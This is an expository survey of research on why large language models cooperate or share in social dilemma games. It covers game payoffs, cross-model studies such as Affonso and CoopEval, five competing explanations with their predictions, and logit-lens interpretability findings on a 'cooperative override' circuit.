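# Competing explanations for language model prosociality in social dilemmas

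## Social dilemmas and how language models behave in them

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if none do. Economists and psychologists study these dilemmas with small games played for points or money. Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and often find that the models share, contribute and cooperate more than people do. Such choices are called prosocial, whatever their cause, because they benefit others and lower the chooser's own payoff.

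Researchers disagree about why language models play generously in social dilemmas. Models learn from a large amount of human writing, much of which favors fairness. Companies then train them to be helpful and polite. The most famous games also appear in many textbooks, along with their solutions. Any of these could produce generous play, and it matters which one does once a model buys, bargains or settles disputes on somebody's behalf. For example, a model that is generous only because it recognizes a famous game might not be generous in an unfamiliar deal.

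### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Game theorists give the four possible payoffs conventional letters. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, to each when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the common values 5, 3, 1 and 0 it looks like this, the first number in each cell being the row player's points:

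| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Because it earns more in either case, defection is the dominant choice. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. For repeated play, textbooks usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

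The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of n players starts with an endowment E, and player i puts some amount g_i into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Player i ends up with

payoff_i = E − g_i + m × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n), where m = r / n.

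The marginal per-capita return, m, is what a player gets back for each point put in the pool. A contributor loses points when m is below 1, but the group's total still grows if m is above 1/n.

With four players, 20 points each and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4, each contributed point returns 0.4 to every player, including the giver. The group receives 1.6 in total, so the giver loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 points and each player finishes with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each finishes with 20. A single free-rider among three full contributors keeps 20 and collects 0.4 × 60 = 24, for a total of 44, while the contributors get 24 each. A lone full contributor among three free-riders finishes with 8, and the others with 28. A player gains 12 points by withholding all 20 instead of contributing them, whatever the others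 do.

Three further games divide money between two players. In the dictator game, one player splits a sum with another who has no say, so a purely self-interested player would give nothing. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, leaving both with nothing, so the first player may make a generous offer just to avoid refusal. In the trust game, one player sends part of an endowment to a second, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to send back. The first player can have a selfish reason to send money, since the second may return more, but the second player only loses money by returning it if the game is played once. Giving in the dictator game and returning money in the trust game are therefore the hardest of these choices to explain by self-interested calculation.

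### How a model becomes an assistant

Developers build a language model in stages, and the explanations for prosocial play differ over which stage is responsible. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers show it a large collection of web pages, books and code, and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns higher probability to the word fragment that comes next. A base model has not been trained specifically to answer questions, so if its input describes two players dividing 100 dollars, it continues the passage the way such passages usually continue.

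All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts text, but the text is now example requests with good answers. This teaches the model to respond as an assistant would. In the next stage, preference optimization, people or another model compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely and the rejected kind less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate scoring model to the comparisons, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, without a scoring model. Some developers also reward answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

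Most companies offer the public only the finished assistant. A few developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also release versions from earlier stages of training, so researchers can test a model on the same game before and after assistant training. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) assembled seven such model families for this comparison in *COOPSHIFT*.

### How much models cooperate

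*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds and the full history of play so far. The action labels (the names of the options) were neutral letter pairs, such as J and F, that changed from trial to trial. Averaged over ten cooperation games, the rate of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

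In the meta-analyses that Affonso cites, people cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contribute an average of 37.7 percent of their endowment in public goods games. Ultimatum offers average about 40 percent of the sum, senders in the trust game pass on about half, and dictators typically give away 20 to 30 percent.

The two extreme models did not face the same opponents, so the gap between them should be interpreted with care. Claude Opus 4.6 was among nine expensive models that played only against fixed computer strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, with a single trial for each combination. GPT-5 Nano was among sixteen cheaper models that also played against themselves and one another. Opus 4.6 tended to reciprocate, cooperating in 92.8 percent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5 percent after its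 opponent had defected, so a different mix of opponents would have given it a different average cooperation rate.

Cooperation rates still vary widely among models that faced similar opponents. Among the sixteen cheaper models, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8 percent of the time, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 1.5 percent. Among the nine that met only fixed strategies, Opus 4.6 cooperated most and GPT-5.3 least, at 23.0 percent. The models differ even more in the opening round, when they have no earlier moves to respond to.

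| Model | Opponents | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | fixed strategies | 71.5% | 100% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | fixed strategies | 69.0% | 100% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | fixed strategies | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | fixed strategies | 53.7% | 89.7% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | strategies and models | 8.3% | 12.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | strategies and models | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

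The last column is the most informative about prosociality. Early in a ten-round game, even a selfish player may cooperate to keep a reciprocating partner friendly, but in a final round that both sides know to be final, cooperating only loses points. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 percent of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6 percent of ninth rounds and 56.9 percent of tenth rounds, while Affonso puts the usual human figure for the final round at 10 to 20 percent. Across all rounds, the two models appear to differ only in how much they cooperate, but in the last round only Opus 4.6 gives up points to do so. Affonso reads its behavior as cooperation for its own sake, but allows that the Claude models may just not apply end-of-game reasoning to these decisions.

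The average also mixes rather different games: four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games, a shared resource that collapses under heavy use, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only when it is not too full. The shared resource and the bar are not social dilemmas in the strict sense, because neither has a choice that is best whatever others do. In the harshest of the prisoner's dilemmas, T is 7 and R is 3, which breaks the condition on turn-taking because two players who alternately exploited each other would score 7 points a round between them, against 6 from steady cooperation. The cooperation rate across these games is a fair measure of how models differ, but a poor estimate of how often any of them would make a sacrifice.

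In games where both sides profit from matching each other's choices, all 25 models had coordination rates between 62 and 85 percent. Their strategic reasoning scores were also close together, so low cooperation in some models was not simply a failure to follow the rules. Cooperation varied by developer and release. It rose from 8.3 percent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash, while among OpenAI's smallest models it fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so the decline did not extend to all of the company's models. Affonso attributes these differences chiefly to each company's training methods, but acknowledges that such observational data cannot identify the mechanism.

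### When the same models defect

A second large study, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), got very different results. It tested six model set-ups in four games, each played once: a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0; a three-player public goods game with a marginal per-capita return of 0.5; a version of the trust game; and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers name prices and the one who names the lower price takes a bonus at the other's expense. The newer models defected almost without exception, often in 100 percent of cases, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and in the public goods game it free-rode in roughly 80 percent of its decisions.

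Even GPT-4o's half is doubtful evidence of generosity. The researchers let each model submit probabilities over the options instead of a single choice, and they observed GPT-4o identify one action as dominant but still spread its probability to "stay unpredictable". A model that plays partly at random will sometimes cooperate without regard to anyone's welfare.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash appear in both studies. In Affonso's games they cooperated 69.0 and 56.8 percent of the time, respectively, and Sonnet cooperated in every opening round. In CoopEval, both defected. At least three differences between the set-ups could explain this. CoopEval's baseline games lasted one round, while Affonso's lasted ten. Most models in CoopEval had to reason step by step before answering. Every CoopEval prompt also included the objective of maximizing the model's own total points, whereas Affonso's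 published sample prompt contains the rules, the history and a question, but no stated goal.

CoopEval partly tests the first difference. Tewolde and colleagues kept the models and the selfish instruction the same but had the models play repeatedly with the same partner, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time. Average earnings rose from 7 to 59 percent, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The models' written reasons were mostly about their own payoff and strategy. So a good deal of cooperation in repeated games does not require a prosocial tendency, and that may include some of the cooperation Affonso recorded before the final round. Strategic self-interest does not explain why the Claude models cooperated in the final round, because a selfish player who knows the round is the last gains nothing later by cooperating.

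CoopEval establishes that recent models will defect when the prompt plainly states a selfish goal, but it does not isolate the effect of wording. Its prompts avoid loaded words by never naming the game and by labeling the options A0 and A1. But they also instruct models to maximize points, and Affonso's models cooperated readily under equally neutral labels. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, nevertheless summarizes CoopEval as showing that models defect in one-shot dilemmas "once loaded framing is removed". A better lead on the effect of wording, which Crayton also reports, is Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's finding of an internal circuit that suppresses the selfish solution when the prompt names the prisoner's dilemma and is inactive under neutral labels.

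### What needs explaining

These results show that prosociality varies with the model, the game and the set-up, so it is not a fixed property of language models that must have a single cause. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly show it. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated in only 19.9 percent of choices in Affonso's cooperation games, but its score for trusting behavior, 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, was slightly above the average for Anthropic's models. The two models that both studies tested went from frequent cooperation to near-total defection when the set-up changed.

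Affonso's 25 models all learned from huge collections of human text and went through assistant training. An explanation based on either fact has to account for why some of them still played almost entirely selfishly. Differences in the text, the training or what came afterwards may be the reason. Any explanation must also account for why a model that otherwise always cooperates in the first round stops doing so when given a sentence about maximizing points, or when the game lasts one round instead of ten.

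## Five explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why language models play generously, and more than one can be true. Some address how a model acquired a prosocial tendency, while others address what in a prompt brings it out.

### The explanations

According to the text-norm explanation, models absorb ideals of fairness and sharing from the writing they learn to predict, before any assistant training. If people write about generosity more approvingly than they practice it, a model trained on their writing will tend to continue a story about dividing money with a fair division. The explanation only loosely specifies what triggers this behavior. A model might treat a prompt as a question of sharing because of a word like "share" or because of the payoffs alone. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, a summary of research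 on the ultimatum game, suggests that models may act fairly because human text dominates their training data.

The helpfulness explanation attributes prosociality to post-training. On this account, assistants earn approval by serving the user, and the habit of putting someone else's wishes first carries over to the other players in a game. The presence of someone to benefit or obey triggers the behavior. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a system for reporting model misbehavior in the style of medical case reports, lists cooperation learned from helpfulness training among a model's built-in dispositions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which human raters prefer cooperative and fair answers, so models learn the behavior people endorse instead of the way people actually behave.

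The avoidance explanation also attributes prosocial choices to post-training, but specifically to the habits of politeness and refusal it instills. It predicts that a model will avoid an option that sounds rude or harmful, because of wording such as "defect" or "exploit", regardless of who gains or loses. The psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder came close to this idea in a study of moral advice. They suggested that altruistic answers could result from fine-tuning models to avoid harm and promote helpfulness, as reported in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Their suggestion combines two causes that can operate separately, since a model can avoid a harsh word without helping anyone.

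According to the standpoint explanation, a model may be able to describe accurately what a selfish player would want and still not adopt those wants as its own when the prompt gives it a role with a stake in the outcome, for example by beginning "You are Player A". Assistant training may cause this, because it rewards answering as one consistent character, but the explanation does not depend on that cause. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, raised the underlying question by testing whether GPT-3.5 could turn descriptions of selfish, competitive, cooperative and altruistic behavior into matching play.

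The recall explanation is that models learned famous games and their answers from textbooks, articles and published experiments. A model recognizes a game by its name, usual story or standard payoffs, and repeats the answer it learned. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) raises this as a general doubt about simulated societies, since models that appear to interact may be reproducing experiments they have read. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made the same objection to experiments in which groups of models settle on a shared name for something.

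Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, cite Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, for the view that reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-4 prosocial. But Brookins and DeBacker tested GPT-3.5. In their abstract they describe preferences "embedded" in the model without giving a cause, and they give none in the notes to their replication files. Until someone finds a passage in the article itself that supports the attribution, their study should count as an observation that needs explaining, not as support for the helpfulness explanation.

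Evidence on each of the five explanations appears under "Norms learned from text before any assistant training", "Training to be a helpful assistant", "Politeness, refusal and the avoidance of harmful-sounding choices", "Difficulty in taking a self-interested standpoint" and "Recall of known answers to famous games".

### Origin and trigger

The text-norm and helpfulness explanations mainly concern where a model learned a tendency. Avoidance, standpoint and recall mainly concern what produces the tendency when the model reads a prompt, although each also has a likely origin.

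An explanation of where a behavior comes from can therefore be true together with an explanation of what triggers it. For example, a model might learn from ordinary writing that equal division is fair, but apply the lesson only when it recognizes the dictator game. The text-norm and recall explanations would then both be correct. Or training to be helpful might teach a model to prefer agreeable words, and the model might cooperate because "Defect" sounds disagreeable. Helpfulness training would then be the origin of the cooperation, and avoidance of the word "Defect" would be its trigger.

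Much of the apparent disagreement between studies disappears once claims about the origin of cooperation are separated from claims about what triggers it. Affonso attributes differences in cooperation to company training, and the strategic competence that models share to formal and logical material in pretraining. Both claims are about origin and leave open what in a prompt triggers cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos address the trigger, describing a circuit that responds to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". That response could have originated in stories that praise cooperation or in training with raters who preferred cooperative answers.

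Examining the internals of a finished model also does not show which stage of training produced its behavior. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for internal features that drive giving. They asked whether a generous choice reflects a general pattern for social decisions or only cues in one particular setting. That question concerns what triggers giving, and a feature that controls giving could have formed at any stage of training.

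Jeong argues that the same misbehavior can come from a model's weights or from its instructions, and that the two cases need different repairs. The same is true of a purchasing agent that concedes too much. If a single word in the prompt triggers the concessions, the agent's owner can replace that word. If the agent concedes whenever someone else stands to gain, rewording the prompt will not help much, and the developer may have to change the training.

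### The predictions

The table starts from a case in which a post-trained model plays a social dilemma once, for its own points, against a stranger, with options called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Each column changes one feature of this case, except the first, which compares a base model with its post-trained version. The cells show what should happen to the share of prosocial choices if only that row's explanation applied. "No prediction" means the explanation is compatible with more than one result.

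| Explanation | Base to post-trained | Neutral action labels | Selfish option is the default | Others gain more, same cost | Selfish persona | Predicting a stranger's choice | A user receives the model's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text norms | no change | no prediction | no change | no prediction | falls | no change | no prediction |
| Helpfulness | rises | no change | no prediction | rises | falls | falls | falls |
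| Avoidance | rises | falls | falls | no change | no change | falls | no change |
| Standpoint | no prediction | no change | no change | no prediction | no change | falls | falls |
| Recall (of a cooperative answer) | no prediction | falls | no change | no change | falls | no prediction | no change |

The text-norm row has "no prediction" under neutral labels because a model could have attached the ideal of fairness either to words or to outcomes. Replacing "Cooperate" with "Circle" tests this more precisely than changing the whole story, because it does not change the relationship between the players. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines strategic robustness as unchanged choices when the prompt changes but the payoffs do not, and compares a business setting with sharing among friends. That changes the relationship as well as the wording, and people generally expect more generosity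 from a friend than from a business partner.

Of the explanations, one predicts less cooperation when the selfish option is pre-selected, and another might. The avoidance explanation predicts it because a model that avoids choosing "Defect" may still be willing to leave it in place, which requires no harmful-sounding act. The helpfulness explanation might predict it too, depending on the notice that comes with the default. A helpful model may take "the system suggests" as a request, but it has no request to follow if the notice only mentions that a value has been filled in.

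However, a fall in this column would be weak evidence for avoidance, because a model may accept any default. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) included a check for this in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*. In their shared-resource game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens. They pre-filled several values with a strategic meaning, such as 11, which is about best for the group, and 18, which is about what self-interested players would take, as well as 26, which no standard of play recommends. Only a tendency to accept defaults can lead a model to choose 26, so avoidance becomes a plausible explanation only if a selfish default attracts choices more strongly than 26 does.

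The payoff column must specify which payoff changes, because raising the benefit to others and raising the cost to the chooser test different things. Liu and colleagues use a donation game in which a player pays c to give b to each of two others, so they can increase b while holding c fixed. When b increases, a model that aims to be of service should give more often, while one that avoids harsh words or repeats a remembered answer should give at the same rate. The text-norm explanation is compatible with either result, since some written ideals favor equal shares and others favor doing the most good. The standpoint explanation makes no prediction here because it specifies which interest the model leaves out but not what the model considers instead.

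Raising c, the number of points a model gives up, would distinguish the five explanations less well. Only the text-norm explanation offers a reason to expect less giving, which is that written ideals excuse people from very large sacrifices, and that reason is weak. The test is still useful because a model that gives less as c rises is taking its own points into account, and the other four explanations do not allow for that.

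The selfish persona is a short instruction. Zhang and colleagues made the decision-maker generous or selfish by changing a single word in the prompt. The helpfulness explanation predicts a fall because the persona comes from the user, and a model trained to serve users should play the part it is given. The text-norm explanation also predicts a fall, because fiction and journalism contain many people who act selfishly. The recall row lists "Falls" because the persona happens to resemble the way textbooks usually introduce these games, which is to assume that each player cares only about their own payoff. The persona could therefore call up the textbook answer. The standpoint explanation predicts no change, which is its most distinctive prediction.

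Asking a model what a stranger would choose should reduce prosocial answers if politeness, helpfulness or an unfamiliar role produced them, because the model no longer has to choose the harsh option or adopt anyone's interests, and an accurate forecast is the most helpful reply. The text-norm explanation predicts no change, because a model that learned about people from flattering descriptions should expect strangers to be generous too. Shapira and colleagues argue that if post-training teaches models what people endorse, the models' forecasts will also be idealized. Their version of the helpfulness explanation therefore also predicts no change.

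In the last column, the model plays on behalf of a user who receives whatever it earns. The helpfulness explanation predicts that the model will be less prosocial, because keeping points serves the user. The standpoint explanation predicts the same, because working on a user's behalf is an ordinary task for an assistant and doesn't require it to pretend to be selfish. The text-norm explanation makes no clear prediction, because people praise both fairness to the other player and loyalty to the user in writing.

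### Two right answers to the same game

Unlike the other four explanations, the recall explanation requires a researcher to know which answer a model remembers before predicting how it will play, because famous games have more than one well-known answer. Game theory texts teach that defection is the dominant choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but popular accounts often present the game as a lesson in the value of cooperation. The dictator game has at least three answers a model might have read: give nothing, split equally, or give the modest share that people give on average in experiments. If any of these counts as recall, the explanation fits almost every result.

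Textbooks do not give a single answer for repeated games either. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever, and that after every round another follows with probability δ. Using the payoff letters T, R and P from the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always cooperates expects R / (1 − δ) in total. One who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

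δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Liu and colleagues tell their models that there is a 99 percent chance of another round, so a self-interested player would cooperate with such a partner. In a game with a known final round, the standard answer is to defect throughout, because the reasoning for defecting in the final round then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. A model repeating what it learned from a textbook could therefore cooperate in one study and defect in another.

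The recall row of the table assumes that the recalled answer is to cooperate or split equally, because recall could not otherwise explain generous play. If the recalled answer is to defect, neutral labels should increase prosocial choices, and a selfish persona should have no effect.

The same ambiguity can make an otherwise good test misleading. Bin Tareaf altered the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperation became the better choice whatever the other player did. He then tested whether models followed the new payoffs or the result recorded in human experiments. A model that had memorized "cooperate" would appear to follow the payoffs. He also asked models, outside the game, to name the experiment from its instructions. Their answers show whether they recognize the game, but he would need to ask a second question, about the correct choice, to learn which answer they associate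 with it.

Researchers can also supply an answer in the prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told models in their prisoner's dilemma prompts that mutual defection was the equilibrium. They acknowledge that a model that defects may then be following this statement instead of working out the game, and they ran versions without it as a check.

### Pairs that common experiments leave together

In the most common experiment, a fully trained assistant plays a well-known game and researchers compare its choices with human averages. This cannot distinguish between any of the five explanations, because all of them were proposed to account for the same generous choices. With simple variations on the experiment, at least two explanations usually still fit the results.

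Comparing a base model with its post-trained version does not separate helpfulness from avoidance of harsh words, because developers teach both in post-training. Liu and colleagues compare fine-tuned and preference-optimized versions separately, which narrows down when a change occurred, but example answers and preference ratings can each teach a model to be both useful and polite. A better test is to let a user receive the points. A helpful model should then become more selfish, while a model that avoids harsh words should not.

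Avoidance and recall are hard to distinguish by renaming the options, because "Defect" is both an unpleasant word and a sign that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A newly invented game with unpleasant labels could distinguish them, since the labels should still deter a model that avoids harsh words but the model would have no familiar game to recall. Bin Tareaf used such labels in one condition, renaming the options as acting fairly and exploiting, but the games were well known.

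When a base model plays generously in a famous game, its generosity could come from text norms or from recall of the game, because both come from pretraining. A new cover story with the same payoffs can help distinguish them, provided that the story is still recognizably about sharing. The generosity should persist under the new story if it comes from a general ideal of fairness, but not if it comes from recall.

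The helpfulness and standpoint explanations make the same predictions about how a model forecasts a stranger's choice and how it plays for a user. Giving the model a selfish persona should separate them, since a helpful model would follow the instruction and a model that cannot adopt the role would not. But if prosociality fell under the persona, helpfulness, text norms or recall could explain it, and a model may have more than one of these tendencies. Researchers therefore need to vary several conditions in the same experiment and observe how they interact, as in "A combined experiment to separate the explanations".

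## Norms learned from text before any assistant training

A language model could become generous before anyone trains it to be helpful. In pretraining, developers adjust its probabilities for the next word fragment to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

loss = −log p(actual next fragment | preceding text)

A language model's average prediction loss in pretraining is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the text. The model therefore learns how people write about sharing, which may differ from how they share. Suppose that 30 in 100 people split a sum equally, but 60 in 100 written accounts describe an equal split, because writers tend to recommend fairness and to make sympathetic characters fair. A model that matched the frequencies in these accounts would give an equal split a probability of 0.6, twice the real rate.

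From text in which people approve of cooperation, a model could learn to favor cooperative outcomes or just the word "cooperate". People mostly write "cooperate" about conduct they approve of and "defect" about traitors, so a model may pick "Cooperate" with little regard to the payoffs. If the options have meaningless names, only a model that favors cooperative outcomes should still tend to cooperate.

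Human writing is plausibly more generous than human behavior. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos appeal to the cooperative tone of human text, but they offer this as an interpretation and did not measure it. Human text also contains a lot of crime and war, as well as textbooks that recommend defection.

### Samples between the average and the ideal

There is better evidence that models blend what is common with what is good. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a hundred values for the hours people spend on it, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. Each value came with a grade between A+ and D-. They then asked the model to pick a sample number of hours.

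GPT-4's picks averaged 46.7 hours over a hundred runs when longer hours had the better grades, and 36.5 when shorter hours did. They stayed at about 45 when hours near the mean had the best grades, and random grades produced no significant shift. GPT-4 also reported the average correctly in every condition, so misjudging the numbers does not explain the shifts. The picks shifted much more toward short hours than toward long ones, which the theory does not predict.

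Sivaprasad and colleagues then asked for the average, the ideal and a sample value for 500 real concepts, such as daily hours of television. If A is the average a model reports, I its ideal and S its sample, their normalized measure of the pull works out to

(A − S) / (A − I),

which is 0 when the sample equals the average and 1 when it equals the ideal. In a dictator game where people give 25 percent on average and the ideal is 50 percent, a model that gave 40 percent would score 0.6. Across the 500 concepts, the samples fell on the ideal side of the average significantly more often than chance would allow.

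These results show that ideals can shift a model's answers even when the model isn't told to pursue them, but they do not establish that the ideals came from pretraining. In the glubbing experiment, the ideal was in the prompt. The 15 models in the wider study included pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but most of the others had already been trained as assistants. The researchers' project page, also titled *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports that this effect grows with model size and assistant training, but leaves open whether the ideals come from pretraining text or human feedback.

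*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces distorted sampling to post-training, after which models can describe a distribution but not sample from it. That could explain why a model's answers vary too little, but not why GPT-4's answers moved toward whichever end of the scale had the good grades.

### What the action words do

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos provide the most detailed evidence on whether approval depends on words or outcomes. They had four post-trained models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The system prompt described the model as a rational agent whose goal was to maximize its own cumulative payoff. In the simplest condition, the model had to answer with one word.

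Despite the selfish goal, the three larger models cooperated in every round of all ten runs. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, defected in about 98 percent of rounds. The researchers then altered the prompt step by step. They removed the statement that mutual defection is the equilibrium, presented the game as an unnamed decision task, doubled every payoff and added 1, and finally replaced Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. The table gives the share of rounds in which Player A cooperated.

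| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Named game, equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Unnamed task, usual payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed task, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Unnamed task, Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models cooperated even without the game's name or its familiar numbers, but not without the original words on the options. The rescaled payoffs of 11, 7, 3 and 1 preserve the relative gains and losses, so that step tests whether models depend on the standard numbers, not whether they would stop cooperating if defecting offered a larger relative gain.

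Llama-3-8B, by contrast, defected when the prompt named the game and cooperated much more when the prompt did not, even when the options were labeled Circle and Square. Its defection seems to depend on recognizing the prisoner's dilemma, which would fit the recall explanation.

The effect of the words is also less uniform than it appears in the table. The table's percentages come from runs in which each answer was sampled at random according to the model's probabilities. When the program always took the most probable answer, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, even with Circle and Square. Each model had only one such run, and an early choice can determine the rest of a 50-round game, so this result casts doubt on the size of the effect more than on its existence.

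Repetition also complicates the results. When paired with Llama-3-8B, which defected, each of the larger models also defected in nearly all rounds. The larger models therefore cooperate conditionally, which can benefit a self-interested player in a long game. Such self-interest cannot explain the drop in cooperation at the last step of the table, because the game was just as long with Circle and Square. However, one early defection may lead two reciprocating players to defect many more times, so a small effect of the words on each choice could produce a large drop over 50 rounds.

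To test whether models cooperate when nothing about the game is familiar, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and the same neutral labels. In the six that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated in 0 to 39 percent of rounds as Player A, and the researchers conclude that no model locked into cooperation.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, since Llama-3-8B cooperated in 95 percent of rounds in one of the six. The quoted rates also leave out Player B, whose behavior has to be worked out from the study's measure of distance from equilibrium. In a two-player dilemma this measure comes to

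d = √(2a² + 2b²),

where a and b are the shares of rounds in which players A and B cooperate. It is 0 when both always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. In another dilemma Llama-3-8B had a rate of 0 as Player A and a distance of 0.98, which means that its copy cooperated in about 0.98 / √2, or 69 percent, of rounds. For Qwen2.5-72B, Player A's rate never exceeded 1 percent, but Player B's reached about 32 percent.

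Even with Player B included, the larger models cooperated far less often than in the named game, where they reached 100 percent. One of the dilemmas is a particularly good test of a general preference for fair and mutually beneficial outcomes, because mutual cooperation gives each player 7 points and mutual defection gives them 5 and 1. Whatever the other player does, cooperating gives Player A 2 points fewer than defecting, and Player B 1 point fewer. As Player A, the four models cooperated in at most 8 percent of rounds. Such a preference should have produced more cooperation.

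Low cooperation in these games does not show that the models were calculating what was best for themselves. Over all 48 games, Llama-3-70B never came within 0.1 of an equilibrium, and Qwen2.5-72B did so in only 42 percent of them. Some of the play under neutral labels may be mostly noise, perhaps including Llama-3-70B's 52 percent cooperation rate when the options were labeled Circle and Square.

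### Reading a model's leaning layer by layer

The experiments with labels show what triggers cooperation in finished assistants. To learn where the trigger came from, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked inside the models with a method called the logit lens. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers at every word position. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into probabilities for the next word fragment. The logit lens applies that same calculation after an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared only the two action words:

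P(Cooperate) = p("Cooperate") / [p("Cooperate") + p("Defect")]

A value of 0.9 means that "Cooperate" is nine times as probable as "Defect", even if some other word is more probable than both. The main results come from 50 prompts with invented histories in which both players had kept defecting for 5 to 24 rounds.

In Llama-3-8B, the reading favored Defect through the first 24 of its 32 layers, rose to 0.952 in the second-to-last layer, and then fell to 0.393 at the end. The larger models in the study also had a late rise, but a smaller fall. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the rise a cooperative override and the fall a correction.

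| Model | Late peak | Final reading | Distance d, one-word answers | Distance d, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.952 | 0.393 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.970 | 0.589 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.970 | 0.821 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

When the options were labeled Circle and Square, Llama-3-8B showed no late rise, and its final internal reading for the cooperative option was 0.150. With the labels Cooperate and Defect, that reading stayed between 0.359 and 0.393, whether or not the prompt named the game. The labels therefore affected the internal reading as well as the choices of the larger models.

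The researchers also tested whether they could control the reading. They found a direction in Llama-3-8B's activations that separated cooperative from uncooperative prompts, and set the model's value along it in layer 22. Moving that value from one extreme to the other raised P(Cooperate) steadily from 0.000 to 0.925. But when they repeated the search on new prompts, they found an almost unrelated direction that had much less effect in this test.

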